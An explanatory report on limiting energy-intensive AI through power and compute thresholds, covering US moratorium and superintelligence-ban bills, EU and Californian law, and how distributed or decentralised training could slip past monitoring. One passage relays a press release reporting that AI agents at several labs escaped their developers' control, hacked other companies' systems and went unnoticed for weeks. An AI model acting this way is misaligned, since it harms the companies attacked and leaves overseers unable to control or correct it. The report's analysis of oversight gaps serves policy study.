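# Limiting energy-intensive AI for security reasons, and the spread of distributed and decentralised AI

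## Chips, electricity and the case for limiting scale

Limits on energy-intensive AI are laws, treaties and trade rules, some in force and others only proposed, that restrict how much computing hardware or electricity a developer may use for AI, or that impose duties on systems above a certain size. Supporters fear, among other things, that the largest systems endanger national or global security. The limits are easiest to apply while advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centres, because officials can easily notice a building that draws as much power as a city. But engineers have learned to train one model across several sites, and some groups have trained smaller models on scattered computers connected over the internet. How much limits on scale can achieve depends on how widely training is dispersed.

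### Training, inference and clusters

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. To train a model, the developer runs it on huge amounts of text or other data, measures its errors, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them, and repeats this many times. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions.

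Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that many operations.

Even a specialised AI chip has far too little memory to train a large model alone. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that a model of GPT-4's size needs up to 10.8 terabytes of memory during training for its parameters and the associated bookkeeping. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model could fill the memory of 135 chips. Developers therefore link chips into a cluster, connected closely enough to work on one task.

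Some ways of dividing the work make chips swap intermediate results many times within a single step, which requires very fast links over short distances. Data parallelism is less demanding. Several copies of the model each work through their own share of the data, then pool what they have learned so that they stay in agreement. This exchange, called synchronisation, conventionally happens at every step, and every copy waits for the slowest. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe the effect at Meta, where 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips share a 150 MW data centre. When one piece of power equipment nears its limit, the operators slow every chip it feeds, because a few slow chips would hold up the whole job anyway. Each chip has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the others, about 800 times as fast as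 a fast home line.

Inference needs far fewer chips working together than training does, because each copy of the model runs on its own set of chips and handles users' questions independently. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand splits about equally between training, experiments and inference, so a rule that covers only large training runs would not affect most of the industry's electricity use.

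### From megawatts to FLOP

NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) reports a mean peak of 696 watts in stress tests on the Kestrel supercomputer, which is close to that rating. But the server's processors, fans and network cards also use power. NVIDIA's manual for its eight-chip DGX H100 server gives a maximum of 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. At that maximum, 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW.

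Twenty megawatts, the figure in an American bill called the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would power about 15,000 of them. How long would those chips need for 10^25 FLOP, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk? The H100's advertised speed in the 16-bit number format common in training is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet halves it for ordinary work, because the headline figure assumes a shortcut (sparsity) that skips some of the arithmetic. That leaves 989 trillion. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Patel and Nishball report that leading laboratories get about 40% of peak speed in this format. So:

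10^25 ÷ (15,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or a little under three weeks.

This assumes that every chip works on one model without interruption and that all 20 MW goes into servers. The second assumption is generous. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database adds 14% for switches and other computing equipment outside the servers, then a further 20 to 40% for cooling and electrical losses at peak load. If the 20 MW must also cover these, it can power fewer chips.

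| What the 20 MW covers | kW per H100 | H100s | Days to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers only | 1.3 | 15,000 | 20 |
| All computing equipment | 1.45 | 13,800 | 21 |
| The whole site | 1.7–2.0 | 10,000–11,500 | 25–30 |

Number formats matter more than cooling. Many developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed. At the 35% utilisation that Patel and Nishball give for 8-bit training, the 15,000 chips would finish in eleven days. Published conversions do not always state clearly which number format and utilisation they assume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. On the 16-bit assumptions above, they would take eighteen days. The one-week figure requires 8-bit arithmetic at about half of peak speed.

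A limit in megawatts also restricts how fast chips can compute, but not how much they can compute in total. In 100 days, no longer an unusual length for a training run, the same 15,000 chips would reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice Patel and Nishball's figure for GPT-4. Training Grok 4 on them would take two years and eight months. Twenty megawatts is thus plenty for training a model that led the field in 2023, but very little for a current one. The site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and has about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone, about fifty times the 20 MW limit.

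Newer chips do more computing per watt. Ardestani and colleagues say the GB200 delivers twice the H100's performance per watt, which would cut the three weeks to about ten days. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40% a year. At that rate, the amount of computing possible within a fixed power limit doubles about every two years. Operators can also get more computing from the same power supply by running more chips at less than full power. Meta's engineers calculated that they would get the most from their site by limiting each GB200 to 80% of its maximum power and installing more of them, because reducing a chip's power lowers its speed by a smaller proportion.

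Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a site's total 8-bit speed by that of one H100. The result can be used to compare sites' computing speed, but it doesn't show how much electricity they use.

### Security reasons for a limit

The most far-reaching security argument concerns loss of control. Developers might build a system that is more capable than people and has aims nobody intended, and then be unable to correct it or switch it off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from the belief, held by a growing number of experts, that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of such an agreement, is motivated by the same concern and aims to halt what it calls the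 "race to godlike AI".

The argument for limiting compute starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as training compute grows. If more capable systems are more dangerous, the size of a training run is a rough proxy for risk. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, which weakens that proxy. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that whether this defeats a limit depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. If the concern is the most capable system at any given time, that system will probably still come from the few developers with the most hardware. But a fixed compute threshold gives less protection each year against systems that reach a fixed level of ability. For this reason, the 2025 draft treaty restricts some research on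 algorithms as well as hardware.

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network may not need a model close to the best. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which achieved superhuman performance at predicting protein structures after training with under 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. A compute limit low enough to cover specialised models of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Compute still constrains misuse at inference, since a person who has downloaded a powerful model needs expensive hardware to run thousands of copies.

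Governments also want to limit AI because they fear a rival state's gain. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to hamper the training of leading models there. A government with this motive wants a limit that binds its rival and will see a cap on its own companies as helping the other side, whereas people who fear loss of control want a limit that binds every developer. One policy can still serve both aims. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong export controls, together with very strong protection of trained models against theft, might preserve the American lead for a while, which would let Washington regulate the most advanced AI at home without worrying that it would simply appear elsewhere.

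Other people want fewer or smaller data centres for reasons unrelated to security. S&P Global reports that Dominion Energy, which serves the largest concentration of data centres in America, has 70 GW of connection requests pending, and that connecting to the grid takes more than six years in the busiest markets. Households worry that they will pay for the new lines and power stations. Kim, Farchi Behar and colleagues (2026) project that data centres of all kinds could use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about 3% of world demand, and that gas and coal will supply part of this.

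Concerns about energy use and concerns about security can lead to the same restriction, but different measures would address them. A company that builds its own gas plant takes pressure off the grid but adds to emissions. If it agrees to use less power whenever the grid is under strain, local residents may have few remaining objections. Neither step makes the company's AI model any safer. A cap on training compute might do little to lower electricity bills if the company uses the same data centres for inference instead.

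### Why regulators reach for hardware

Compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because chips are physical objects, while the others are information that can be copied across borders unseen. Heim and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable: large concentrations of it are detectable, suppliers can exclude buyers, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can design the most advanced chips, manufacture them or make the machines that the factories need. Cost also limits who can build large sites. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the equipment for even a 20 MW site would cost about $760 million.

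Detection relies largely on cooling equipment. Modern AI chips run so hot that this equipment stands outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's researchers use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and from that how much power its computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure stated in a permit. They think 80% of their estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

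Finding every site is difficult. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 2026 (plausible range 30–79%). Sites under 100 MW are easy to miss, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling. Photographs also do not show whose model is running inside. The number of sites to monitor grows quickly as the power threshold falls. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centres above 100 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

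Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory and supplement this with searches for secret buildings. Heim and colleagues favour compute governance in general, but warn that intrusive versions could infringe civil liberties and entrench the power of whoever controls the hardware, including governments.

### How many places, how many parties

Everything above assumes that a large training run happens in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) classifies training runs by how many locations house the chips and how many parties contribute them. Conventionally, one party trains a model in one location, as xAI did with Grok 3. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres but kept control of the whole run. For INTELLECT-1, many contributors supplied machines in many locations. The remaining combination, in which many parties pool chips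 in one location, is hypothetical.

Distributed training, in their terms, takes place at physically distant sites under one central organisation. Decentralised training uses computers contributed by a community and has no central coordinator. Usage varies, and Epoch AI says companies "decentralize" training when they spread it across their own data centres, which is distributed training under these definitions.

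Both arrangements depend on the same technical advance. Newer methods let copies of a model run independently for much longer between exchanges, often reducing communication by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. These methods do not reduce the total amount of computation. Fifty sites of 20 MW still need roughly the same chips and electricity as one gigawatt site, so controls on the sale of chips remain relevant.

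Distributed and fully decentralised training runs differ in who can be held to account. A distributed run has an identifiable company behind it, which a regulator can order to report its total compute or to stop. In a fully decentralised run, participants' machines would coordinate directly with one another and reorganise whenever one dropped out. Kryś and colleagues see no obvious point at which an authority could intervene in such a run if the model turned out to be dangerous. No project was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025. A run with many contributors may still send its updates through a single server, or rely on one organisation to assign the work and monitor the machines, and in either case an authority has somebody to approach.

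## The AI Data Center Moratorium Act: a limit set in megawatts

On 25 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States until Congress passes a set of laws on AI. One of its criteria for an AI data centre is the capacity to draw more than 20 MW.

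The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day, and at the end of August LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) still listed no other action and no sponsor besides Sanders. On 24 June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which has nine cosponsors. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

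### What counts as an AI data centre

The definition covers buildings, equipment, structures and "other stationary items, such as server racks". Together these form an AI data centre if they meet all three of the following requirements:

1. They stand on a single site, or on sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected".
2. One entity owns or operates them, or several entities under common control do. It makes no difference how many companies occupy the building.
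3. Either the operator uses them to develop or run AI models "at scale", or they can draw more than 20 MW and have one of two features: racks that can each receive at least 20 kW, or cooling that brings liquid to the hardware.

The ownership wording prevents some evasions. A company could not divide a campus among its subsidiaries and present each building as a separate small site. A landlord's 50 MW building rented to ten AI companies would count as one 50 MW data centre, not ten 5 MW ones.

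The 20 MW figure applies to rated capacity as well as peak load, so a larger site would not be exempt if it kept its load below 20 MW. The figure also seems to include cooling, because the definition covers everything on the site. If so, a 20 MW site full of H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

The power test does not mention AI. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the Energy Department uses to simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 MW and has liquid cooling, so a successor would appear to count as an AI data centre. Yet a 100 MW AI site could fail the test if its operator put a single DGX H100 server in each rack, drawing at most 10.2 kW, and cooled it with air. This would waste floor space and be harder with newer chips that come in liquid-cooled racks. The site would then count only if its operator used it for AI "at scale", which the bill does not define.

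### What would stop, and for how long

Construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites too. Existing data centres of any size could keep running, so Amazon's gigawatt site at New Carlisle could train models throughout the moratorium. The bill therefore restricts growth without capping training compute or the power of existing sites.

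How tightly the bill limits existing sites depends on the word "upgrading", which it also leaves undefined. Replacing old chips with faster ones that use the same amount of power looks like an upgrade, because the definition includes equipment and server racks. If the courts disagreed, existing sites could keep gaining computing power without drawing more electricity.

The moratorium has no expiry date. To end it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly terminate it and that also secure the following:

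- Federal officials review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
- Later data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies, they create union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

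A later Congress could lift the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, because it can repeal any ordinary statute. The conditions are better understood as the sponsors' terms for allowing construction to resume than as limits on Congress.

The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre and could issue subpoenas, require written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. The reports must cover eleven items, including water use, energy use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals. The list omits the number of chips, the models trained at a site and the customers who train them. An inspector could therefore learn how a site affects its neighbours without finding out whether anyone was using it to train a dangerous system.

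The last part of the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other training or deployment "at scale", to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, describes this as a ban on exporting "advanced AI chips and computing hardware". The bill's definition of hardware is much wider, covering any product that contains an integrated circuit, so only the intended use narrows the ban. The drafting is loose here too, because the definition of an AI data centre expressly applies only to the section on construction, and the export section uses the phrase without defining it.

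### Three ways to arrange the same computers

A developer that wants about 950 MW of computing could build a single campus or fifty 19 MW sites in different towns. It could also recruit thousands of strangers who each own a few machines.

| Arrangement | Do the sites count together? | Over 20 MW? | What depends on "at scale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | Yes | Yes | Nothing, if racks are dense or liquid-cooled |
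| Fifty distant sites, one owner | Only if a network link makes them "connected" | Not individually | Whether each site counts |
| Thousands of small sites, many owners | No | No | Whether any site counts |

The campus is the easy case because it has one site and one owner, and any modern AI hardware would meet the rack or cooling condition.

Fifty sites under one owner meet the ownership requirement, but it is unclear whether they are "otherwise connected". If a data link is enough to connect two sites, almost every data centre is connected to every other, and the location requirement excludes almost nothing. Courts usually interpret a general phrase by the specific words beside it, here "contiguous" and "adjacent", so they would probably look for a physical link such as a shared substation. A private fibre line laid so that two sites could train one model is harder to classify. The sponsors'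 summary doesn't resolve this, because it refers only to "connected facilities".

If the sites are not counted together, each is a 19 MW data centre and falls below the power threshold. Whether the Act covers them then depends on what "at scale" describes. If it describes the site, the question is whether 19 MW is large. That is small compared with New Carlisle, but enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If it describes the work as a whole, the owner of any site taking part in a very large training run is using that site to develop AI at scale, so all fifty sites are covered. A single server that answers questions for a chatbot with a hundred million users may also be covered.

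Only the broader reading brings thousands of contributors with different owners under the bill. Even that reading would achieve little, because the moratorium restricts building and upgrading, so people who already have machines could connect them to a shared run without breaking any rule. The Energy Secretary could subpoena each owner, but the bill does not make anyone responsible for the run as a whole.

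The bill also gives no official the power to define "at scale" by regulation, so judges would have to decide what it means. The bill could have closed much of the gap by counting the combined power of all the sites used to train one model. That would cover a company with fifty sites, although officials would need to know which sites were working together, and the quarterly reports would not include that information.

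### How far it is a security measure

The bill opens with a group of ten findings, some of which warn of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and Elon Musk compares it to "summoning the demon". Six of the ten mention lost jobs, while others concern surveillance and the electricity demand of Meta's site in Louisiana. A second group contains calls to slow down or pause, including the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

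The sponsors gave similarly mixed reasons when they announced the bill. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presents it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". In her statement there, Ocasio-Cortez first cites AI surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, then existential harm.

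Only one of the conditions for lifting the moratorium, the review of AI products before their release, deals directly with security. It would not cover a dangerous model that a developer trained in its existing data centres and used only internally, which is one of the main cases for people who worry about loss of control. The conditions on wages, bills and climate could block construction long after Congress had settled on safety rules, and a data centre that met all of them could still train an unsafe model.

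The strongest security argument for the bill is that it would slow the development of AI, leaving more time to prepare for its risks. The delay would be small at first because developers would keep their existing sites, but it would grow as they ran out of room for larger training runs and more users. It would affect harmless uses of AI as much as dangerous ones, and would favour companies that already own large data centres over newcomers.

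### Banning capabilities instead

A later bill, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, puts security first and has no megawatt limit. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published on 3 September, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders cites recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their developers' control and hacked into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents had got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company had taken nearly two weeks to discover it.

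The two lawmakers introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill also prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

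This ban applies regardless of location, so a developer that used fifty small sites to produce a prohibited system would be as liable as one that used a single campus. The ban also covers systems that a company deploys only internally, which the moratorium bill's product review might miss.

A second provision does depend on compute. Stan reports that the bill would pause work on "advanced AI", which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. This threshold also applies to the model rather than to any one building, so splitting a training run among several sites would not avoid it.

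Violations would be hard to find. A 100 MW construction site is visible from the road, but a dangerous ability may come to light only after somebody has built and tested the system. Outsiders cannot easily measure a model's training compute either, so the new department would depend heavily on what developers disclosed. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The penalties Sanders and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* are correspondingly severe: up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

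The superintelligence bill is also vaguely worded. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill defines a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the first precursor it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In their press release, the sponsors said existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. Read literally, the bill would therefore outlaw leading systems already in use, which is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance in Roll Call that it would not pause all AI.

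### Objections and replies

Politicians in both parties object that a slowdown would help China. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the data centre moratorium "idiocy" in March and said it "simply means China's going to move quicker". President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. The bill's own findings give this objection some support. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in favour of slowing down, but both men supported this only if other countries slowed down too, and the bill would halt American construction regardless of what other countries do.

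Sanders's answer in March was the export ban, which his office said would stop "a global race" to build dangerous AI. The ban is also his answer to the worry that companies would build abroad. Few if any countries have laws comparable to the long list in the bill, so at first the ban would probably cut off allies as well as rivals, along with American companies' own data centres overseas. That would make it much harder for companies to build abroad with American hardware. But the ban would not restrict chips that Chinese companies make, and might well win those companies new customers.

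By September the sponsors were putting more weight on diplomacy. The superintelligence bill would have the new department and the State Department pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement, but said no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

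Some critics share the sponsors' concerns but reject a permanent ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one that lasts years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Accused of opposing innovation, Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but that he "would rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Casar replied to the same charge that he, too, wants AI to produce "medical breakthroughs". Neither reply addresses how much useful work a nationwide construction halt would delay.

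Sanders appears to have shifted his effort to the September bill. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, but that Democrats won both chambers in November and he plans to bring it back in January. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) also describes his 2027 plans as a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Either bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

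### Local moratoria and the Texas rules

Limits on data centres have advanced much further outside Washington, mostly for reasons other than security. By March, according to Sanders's office, more than 100 local communities had enacted moratoria and 12 states were considering statewide ones. Giella reports that voters in November's elections passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, and that 70 percent of Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data centre in their area. Driving a developer elsewhere satisfies residents who object to noise or higher bills, but it does not help people who fear the model itself, because the developer can train it in the next county.

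Texas regulates large electricity users without banning them. Its Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, applies to new users with a demand of 75 MW or more at a single site, whether they train AI models, mine bitcoin or make steel. They must pay for studies of their grid connection and disclose whether they have requested power for the same project elsewhere in the state, which helps planners avoid counting the same demand twice. In an emergency the grid operator can order them to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators. A company training a model at such a site might lose a few hours, then resume from the last saved copy.

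## Training thresholds in European and Californian law

The European Union and California count the operations used to train a model, wherever the computers are. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers that cross either threshold must assess risks and report incidents, but may train models of any size. A draft treaty from 2025 would instead ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

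The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also required reports on any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, but only if the machines were in a single data centre. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

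### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A developer can estimate the compute for pretraining in advance from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

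C ≈ 6 × N × D

To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

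That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the Californian one. The 15,000 H100s that 20 MW can power would need about two and a half months to do that much computation. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N should include only the active parameters. Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate.

Both laws count compute used outside pretraining toward their thresholds. The European total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". A model that starts below either threshold can therefore cross it later.

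### Duties and penalties in the European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

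A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies allocate chips long before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite crossing the threshold, but not that safeguards make it harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing the risk rather than removing it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

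Only the Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office, and its power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but not solely because the model crossed 10^25 FLOP.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exclusion matters a good deal to people who worry about loss of control, because it makes it debatable how far the Act's duties apply to a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research.

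### Duties and penalties in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, covers internal use of AI models. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

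Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must send the Office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model evading control, giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

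California's penalties are small. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, whereas the European maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million. The penalty clause covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a smaller company that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have reporting duties but would face no fine under that clause for ignoring them.

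The threshold is easier to change in Europe, where the Commission can amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

### Dividing a run among sites or cloud providers

Neither law makes an exception for training at several sites. The European threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation for a model, and California's to the total for the original run and later modifications. A company that trained one model at fifty 19 MW sites would have to add up all fifty, so it would gain nothing in law by spreading the run. (Who counts as the developer when many independent parties train a model together is a harder question.)

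Regulators may not know of a training run, because the EU relies on the provider to notify the Commission and California relies largely on what developers publish or report. The California legislature evidently saw this problem, since the yearly review must consider whether outsiders can verify which models and developers the law covers.

A developer that rents its computers could also split a training run among several cloud providers, so that none would see all of it. The usual response is to require providers to verify the identity of large customers, as banks do. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required such checks on anyone buying enough compute to train a model the bill covered. The US Commerce Department proposed its own rule the same year. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and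 the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that if checks start at a fixed size, evaders know what size to stay below.

Customer checks therefore work much better if providers share information. They could report verified customers and their total use to one authority, which could add up each customer's purchases and ask it to explain them. The authority would also need to know who owns each customer, or a company could buy through subsidiaries. Providers would have to hand over commercially sensitive records, and the system would miss foreign providers that did not take part and developers that own their hardware.

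### The dispute over compute as a measure of danger

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, argues for using compute as a first filter. No developer can train an advanced model without it. A company can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Because large runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Compute alone cannot establish that a model is dangerous, so the article recommends closer examination of models that cross the threshold.

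The same article acknowledges that particular skills can appear suddenly as compute grows. When OpenAI was developing GPT-3, the early models almost always failed at arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article also cites research suggesting that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in two and a half years.

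Ball argued in autumn 2024 that any compute threshold is hard to maintain. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If lawmakers raise it to exempt them, it misses smaller models that have caught up with the largest earlier ones. He noted that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion, on key benchmarks within 18 months. Models can also improve by working longer on each question. OpenAI's first o1 models did this, and Ball thought SB 1047 would probably not have covered them. He accepted compute thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest developers talking to the government. He feared that anything stricter would drive development underground, much as the war on drugs did with its targets.

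The EU's AI Act partly addresses this dilemma. Its presumption of systemic risk concerns "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the level of capability required to rise over time. A startup that crosses 10^25 FLOP in 2029 could therefore try to show that its model is far less capable than the best. This would protect small companies from an outdated threshold, but a model well behind the leaders could still help someone build a weapon.

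### Leading models below 10^26

California's threshold already looks too high to cover many leading models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's very largest models may have used more.

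Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but that future models would be much bigger (note reproduced in Willison, 2025). Better algorithms seem to have made much of that growth unnecessary.

Under SB 53, a developer need not publish a transparency report for a model below the 10^26 threshold, however capable it is. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but most of its duties would then concern only that model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a fuller account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a run above 10^26. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments consume so much of it. But SB 53's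 definition does not mention the experiments that come before a training run.

The disclosure also troubles people who want international agreements based on monitoring large clusters. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. That would depend on how widely the best methods spread, because a rival with the same number of chips but without Anthropic's algorithms and data would get a weaker model.

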